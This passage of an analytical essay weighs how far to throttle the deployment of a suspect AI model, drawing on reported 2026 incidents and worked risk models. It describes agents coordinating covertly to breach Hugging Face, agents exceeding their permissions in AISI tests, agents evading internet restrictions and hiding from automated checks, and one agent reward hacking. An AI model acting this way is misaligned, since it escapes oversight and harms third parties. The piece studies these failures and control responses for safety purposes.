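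Comparing the agents' progress with the time OpenAI took to notice gives a rough idea of what fewer agents might have achieved. The first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers about 65 hours after the first message on the main board, and OpenAI's alert came about 253 hours after that message. If progress were proportional to the number of agents, OpenAI would have had to cut the deployment to about a quarter of its size for the alert to come before the commands. Halving it would have delayed the commands until about 14 July, still five days before the alert.

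That calculation assumes the alert would have come at the same time in a smaller deployment, which is doubtful because unusual activity by the agents set it off. In early July, the volume of their traffic had overloaded the package store and led staff to the administrator-level intrusion. With a quarter as many agents, the store might have kept running, and the June intrusion might have gone unnoticed for longer. In this case, running more copies raised the chance of discovery, which cancels some or all of the benefit of running fewer.

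Discovering suspicious activity also helped only if staff acted on it. On 27 June, responders linked such activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff told the responders they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI now estimates that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the alert alone would have given staff a chance to prevent the attack without reducing the number of agents.

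Running more agents did not lead to more confessions. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. If the agents had behaved independently, zero attempts among 1,200 would make a rate above about 0.25 percent per agent unlikely. They often behaved alike, so the evidence is weaker than that. Still, it gives a company little reason to expect that one of its copies will report the others.

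All these conclusions rest on incomplete records. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, not the tens of thousands of others, so they can't compare these agents with ones that worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for them and made errors that they didn't catch for some time. OpenAI's logs and Hugging Face's investigation support much of the broad timeline, so it is more reliable than the reasons given for particular agents' choices.

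### Tests with far fewer copies

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, single agents took unsanctioned actions in a much smaller test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts.

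In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident about an hour after detecting it.

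An agent didn't need a group to act against a real person, and AISI had already given it the internet access that OpenAI's agents had to find for themselves. The instructions in AISI's tests may also have been unclear. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI explained that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they couldn't do on the internet. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved internet use that the test prompt prohibited.

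In AISI's figures, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If runs are independent, the earlier formula gives a small deployment of 10 runs about a 57 percent chance of at least one such run. The chance is 99 percent for 50 runs, and halving that to 25 lowers it only to 88 percent. At this rate, a company that wanted to keep the chance below 10 percent could allow only one run.

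The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 4.5 to 14.4 percent, so the chance of at least one such run in 10 could be anywhere from 37 to 79 percent. The rate also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 accounted for eight or nine of the ten. If AISI had divided the runs evenly among the seven models it tested, each would have had about 17, and the rate for Mythos 5 would have been about half. At that rate, two runs would have been enough for a 75 percent chance of at least one with unsanctioned actions, and choosing a different model would have reduced the number of incidents far more than halving the number of runs.

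The calculation covers unsanctioned actions, not successful attacks. AISI recorded no success in 122 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate between zero and about 2.4 percent per run. If the rate were 0.1 percent, 50 runs would carry a risk of about 5 percent, and halving the number of runs would nearly halve that risk. Some misbehaviour can therefore be almost certain while the chance of harm is still low and responds well to throttling. AISI urged caution, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its admission that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

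Actual breaches have also happened without a group of agents as large as OpenAI's. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Calculating the risk per copy would require the number of runs as well as the number of victims, but the disclosure makes it harder to argue that a breach needs hundreds of agents. It also suggests that AISI's agents may have failed because of their targets or the short time they had, and not because each was working alone.

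### Incidents that come to light

The known incidents are not a random sample of what AI agents do, because large incidents are easier to detect. A group of 1,200 agents sends tens of thousands of messages, overloads servers and leaves traces at several companies, while a single agent that briefly exceeds its permissions may leave one line in a log. Suppose ten large incidents and 100 single-agent incidents happen in a year, and 90 percent of the large ones but only 5 percent of the small ones become public. People would learn of nine large incidents and five small ones, and might wrongly conclude that most incidents involve large groups.

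OpenAI's investigation gives some support to this concern. When the company reviewed the reasoning of agents in training, it found smaller violations it had missed. One agent had copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and training had rewarded it for the result. Nobody outside the company would have noticed, and the case became public only because a much larger incident led OpenAI to look.

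Publicity can also exaggerate the danger of small deployments. A test in which all 122 agents stay within bounds is not news, and developers have more reason to publish a detailed report after an attack than after an uneventful month. The rate of 10 in 122 is more useful than a collection of news stories because it comes from a test with a known number of runs. But people know about that test because something went wrong, so applying its rate to every deployment would probably overstate the risk.

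All three disclosures involved hacking tests, in which developers often remove safeguards and encourage agents to look for weaknesses. An agent that writes ordinary business software usually has less reason to attack anything. But a suspect model might be more careful than these agents. OpenAI and Wijk et al. found little sign that the agents at OpenAI were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, and a model that was hiding from people would presumably avoid overloading a server.

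None of the incidents was a catastrophe. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and closed off its systems, and OpenAI rebuilt its own systems. The agents gained unauthorised access, which might be an early stage of a catastrophic plan, but they didn't gain the kind of covert, lasting foothold that Cotra has forecast. A plan that needs a thousand copies for its final stage could still begin with a breach by one. The incidents provide evidence about how many copies a breach takes, but they provide almost no evidence about the final stage.

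## What each view implies for how far to throttle

A company can learn little from the incidents of 2026 about the shape of its own risk curve, but if it has a suspect model, it still has to pick a throttle level. If it accepts the threshold argument, it should estimate the smallest deployment at which a dangerous plan could work, cut to some margin below that, and lower the limit as its models improve. If it thinks the risk floor is high, it should expect a partial cut to reduce the model's usefulness but leave most of the danger in place, so it has to either accept the risk of running the model or switch it off.

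A safety margin can reduce usefulness more than the threshold itself does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, thinks a dangerous plan needs about 800, and keeps a share of usefulness equal to the square root of the fraction of copies it leaves running. If it were sure of the 800, it could run just under that many and keep 89 percent of the usefulness. But if the minimum might be as low as 200, it has to stay below that. If better models also halve the minimum every four months, and the company reviews its limit only that often, it has to start at 100 copies, which keep only 32 percent. Evidence that ruled out any minimum below 800 would let it start at 400 copies and keep 63 percent. A company that believes in thresholds therefore has a strong commercial reason to study what dangerous plans require.

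### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Usefulness is U = √q, and the annual risk of catastrophe is

R = f + (0.10 − f) × q³,

where f is the risk floor. Switching the model off brings both usefulness and risk to zero. At full deployment, the risk is 10 percent whatever the floor is.

Halving the deployment keeps 71 percent of the usefulness whether the floor f is 0.01 or 0.08. It cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 2.1 percent if f is 0.01, but only to about 8.3 percent if f is 0.08. Risk divided by usefulness falls from 10 points to 3 with the low floor and rises to 11.7 with the high one, so halving passes the earlier test only with the low floor.

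To choose a level, the company also has to put a price on the catastrophe. Let V be the annual value of full deployment and L the loss from a catastrophe. The company wants the q that makes V√q − L × R as large as possible. Calculus gives

q = [V / (6L(0.10 − f))]^0.4,

or full deployment if the formula gives more than 1. The company then has to check that running the model at this level is better than switching it off, which has a net benefit of zero. The table gives the best throttle level for a deployment worth $100 million a year.

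| Loss from a catastrophe | Floor of 1% | Floor of 8% | Even odds of either floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $500 million | 67% | 100% | 82% |
| $1 billion | 51% | 93% | 62% |
| $2 billion | 39% | Off | Off |
| $5 billion | Off | Off | Off |

With the low floor, a partial cut is the best choice for any loss between about $185 million and $4.4 billion. With the high floor, a partial cut is best only for losses between about $830 million and $1 billion, and even then the company should keep the model at 93 percent or higher. Outside that range, it should either run the model at full strength or switch it off.

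All these losses are small for a catastrophe. With the $100 billion loss used earlier, every column implies that the company should switch the model off. Throttling would then be worthwhile only if the floor were below about 0.02 percent a year, and even in that case the company should run the model at about 8 percent of full deployment. But the answer depends on the ratio of L to V, so a deployment worth $10 billion a year would justify the same throttle levels at losses a hundred times larger.

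The company may also ignore losses that other people would bear. If a catastrophe would do $5 billion of damage but the company could lose only $500 million before going bankrupt, it would choose 67 percent with the low floor. If it counted the full $5 billion, it would switch the model off.

When people consider a catastrophe too bad to put a price on, they can cap its risk instead. With a cap of 2.5 percent a year, the company could run at 55 percent of full deployment if the floor were 1 percent, and not at all if it were 8 percent. A cap can also be too loose to limit deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to limit the existential risk from each leading company to, for example, 1 percent a month. That adds up to about 11 percent a year, so if all the risk in this example were existential,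 the company could run at full deployment with either floor.

### When the company is unsure of the floor

The last column of the table is for a company that gives each floor a 50 percent chance. Because risk rises in a straight line with f, the company can use the average floor, 4.5 percent, in the formula. If a catastrophe would cost $2 billion, this company should not run the model at all. Running it at 39 percent would gain the company about $32 million a year if the floor were low, but lose it about $100 million a year on average if the floor were high. A company should therefore run the model only if it thinks the chance of the high floor is below about one in four.

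It can be worth taking some risk to learn which floor is correct. If the two are equally likely, running the model at 39 percent for three months has an expected cost of about $9 million compared with switching it off. If those three months settled the question, the company would have a 50 percent chance of finding that it could continue safely enough and earn $32 million a year, for an expected gain of $16 million a year. That gain would cover the cost in a little over six months.

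This reasoning applies only if the model has to stay deployed for the company to learn the answer. If staff could learn as much from old transcripts or from tests on an isolated machine, the company should switch off the deployment while they work. Also, few investigations end with a clear answer, particularly if the model may be waiting for a better opportunity.

### Which dial to cut first

Someone who believes in a threshold would reduce the number of copies first if they fear a plan that needs many copies at once, and reduce speed first if they fear one that must finish before anyone discovers it. A company that can't tell which to expect can limit both the total tokens and the tokens each copy may use per hour. To guard against long attacks, it can also restrict what one run can leave for the next and cap each run at around 10 million tokens, a limit that reduced performance little on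 software tasks in AISI's tests.

Someone who fears a high floor has little reason to cut copies or speed, since the danger would remain after both. Restricting access, however, can lower the floor. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and the floor is 8 percent. Even at the best throttle level, the $100 million deployment has a net benefit of less than half a million dollars a year. If the company then removes the model's access to its own weights and to the training of its successor, and this lowers the floor to 1 percent, the best net benefit rises to about $16 million, even if the restrictions halve the model's usefulness at every throttle level.

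Both views therefore support restricting access first, at least where the work doesn't need it. A company that expects a threshold would then cut copies or speed, while one that still expects a high floor would switch the model off. If the floor comes from the model's extraordinary ability, though, restricting access might not lower it much, and the company would have no reason to delay the shutdown.

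### How long to throttle, and what the time is for

Each month under a throttle carries some risk, so a company should throttle only for as long as its work is making later months safer. In the example, a month at half deployment with the low floor adds about 0.18 percentage points of risk. Suppose the company then runs the model at full deployment for two years, with a total risk of about 19 percent. The throttled month reduces overall risk if the work done in it removes more than about 1 percent of that later risk. With the high floor, the month adds 0.69 points, and the work has to remove nearly 4 percent.

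Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this trade-off for a whole company rather than for one suspect AI model. A deployed model adds risk every month it runs, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A pause in training stops the risk from new capabilities while it lasts, but deployed copies keep adding risk. Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, and asks how much of it a company needs.

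The scenario draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator caps the risk at around 1 percent a month and allows a delay of at most 12 months, because a rival would catch up after that. The final AI is 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to it.

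The company has 30 months in total, including the time it takes to develop the AI. Gan's solution relies on the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. A company that starts development a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of only safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service.

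Customers get no service during those first months, so the plan is closer to a temporary shutdown than to a throttle. They also lose much more if safety research is less productive. At the lowest productivity for which one version of the plan still meets both limits, customers lose 13 percent of the five-year value and get nothing in the first two years, and the chance of catastrophe is still 8 percent. The right length for a pause depends mainly on how much a month of safety research reduces this kind of risk, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this.

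For a suspect model, the most useful work is whatever could change the decision. Staff can look for hidden accounts and copies, test whether the suspicious behaviour returns after retraining, and try to learn what a dangerous plan would require. They can also prepare to operate without the model.

The company should decide in advance when the throttle will end. If it is relying on a threshold, it will use up a fourfold margin in only eight months at the rate of improvement assumed earlier. If it fears the high floor, it faces another 8 percent risk from one more year at half deployment, and nearly 16 percent from two. If it reaches its deadline without lowering the floor, it should usually switch the model off instead of extending the throttle.

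### Falling back on a weaker model

Shutdown costs less if an older model that the company trusts can take over the work. Suppose the fallback model does every job 60 percent as well and adds no risk of its own. Switching off the suspect model then costs 40 percent of the deployment's value instead of all of it, and every break-even point falls to 40 percent of its earlier value. With the low floor, the company should switch off the suspect model if a catastrophe would cost more than about $1.8 billion, down from $4.4 billion. With the high floor, the threshold falls from $1 billion to $400 million.

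A fallback also reduces the value lost in a partial cut. At half deployment, the suspect model alone provides 71 percent of the full value. If the fallback takes over the dropped jobs, the total rises to 88 percent. But a good fallback strengthens the case for shutdown more than the case for a partial cut, because the company is then running the suspect model only for the value the fallback can't provide.

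Programmers coped with losing Claude Fable 5 by switching to a model that was nearly as good. A company that trusts only a year-old model may face a much wider gap. If time horizons double every four months, the older model can manage tasks only about an eighth as long. It could still answer short questions and make small repairs, but the suspect model would keep the longest and most independent jobs, where it would have the most room to pursue a plan of its own.

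The company also needs a reason to trust the fallback other than its age. A weaker model is probably less able to carry out a dangerous plan, but it may have learned similar goals from similar training. The safest choice is a version that the company trained before the suspect model could influence it, running on software that the suspect model didn't write. To have the fallback ready, engineers have to adapt instructions written for the newer model, test the older one on customers' real tasks, and keep enough chips available for it. If a service can't stop for even a few seconds, they may need to keep copies of the fallback running all the time.

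### What developers and regulators have done

Developers have mostly restricted access, sometimes after stopping a model altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early example. The company gave its own staff limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, then withdrew access when the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat service. It spent an hour getting around a restriction, where earlier models had given up, and published the results on GitHub.

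OpenAI used the break to build tests from these failures and to train the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small number of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since access was restored.

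OpenAI's approach is closer to the threshold view, because it treats a small deployment as safe enough to learn from. But the small scale didn't prevent the failures. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but several people had already used the model's method in their own work, so one copy's minor action had effects that OpenAI couldn't undo. The limits also didn't cover everything OpenAI was running. The company admitted in August that its monitoring hadn't applied to every training run and test that used tools.

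After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also slowed the development of new models. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. Slowing development limits the quality of the next model, which throttling the current one can't do. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves enough for about 83 percent of the former work. If usefulness grows with the square root of the amount of work, as in the example, the company keeps about 91 percent of the usefulness.

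The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's decision to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This is closer to the high-floor view, since a single agent's action stopped work on many models. But it wasn't a complete shutdown, because under the announcement's wording the models could still run without tools.

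The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the terms of the restart on 23 October. Its most capable models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, and agents can communicate only with other agents that have authorisation. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI has also set aside substantial computing power to keep attacking its own defences. It will use the results to help decide whether training can go ahead.

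The announced terms mainly restrict what agents can reach, not how many of them run. OpenAI's tests gave it a reason to prefer restricting access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections after the Hugging Face attack, for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. If one weak connection is enough to reach the internet, halving the number of connections may reduce the risk by much less than half. However, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

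Outsiders can't yet judge how well the new restrictions work. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this. The new rules also don't cover customers' use of released models, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* treats as a separate setting.

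The internet restriction has no end date. It lasts until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those improvements would be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, may lead to a stricter procedure. It proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments in a structured form before they continue any training run of this kind. That would at least give a board or an outside assessor a specific argument to reject.

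Anthropic made a similar cut two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, after finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that its new blocking tools stopped all of them when it reran the cases.

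These restrictions are less burdensome if developers can find a substitute for the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI chose a narrower form of isolation, which keeps the agents offline and gives them stored pages to search. It says that training and most tests don't need the live internet. Anthropic has a similar policy, so OpenAI is no longer taking on this kind of burden alone.

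The restricted releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited who could use the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. If the main danger is misuse, limiting which customers get access makes sense on either view, because fewer people can attempt misuse and the developer can choose whom to trust. It does much less to reduce the risk from copies of a suspect model inside the company.

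The EU AI Act uses both reach and capability to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can consider how many people use a model, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. This is closer to the threshold view, since it treats wide reach as part of the danger. But the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, even if it has few users. That is closer to the floor view, because limiting copies or customers doesn't change how the developer trained the model.

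Neither number estimates the critical mass of a dangerous plan. A company could have fewer than 10,000 business users while running tens of thousands of copies on its own research. Designation requires the company to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it lets the company choose the throttle level, including how many copies to run.
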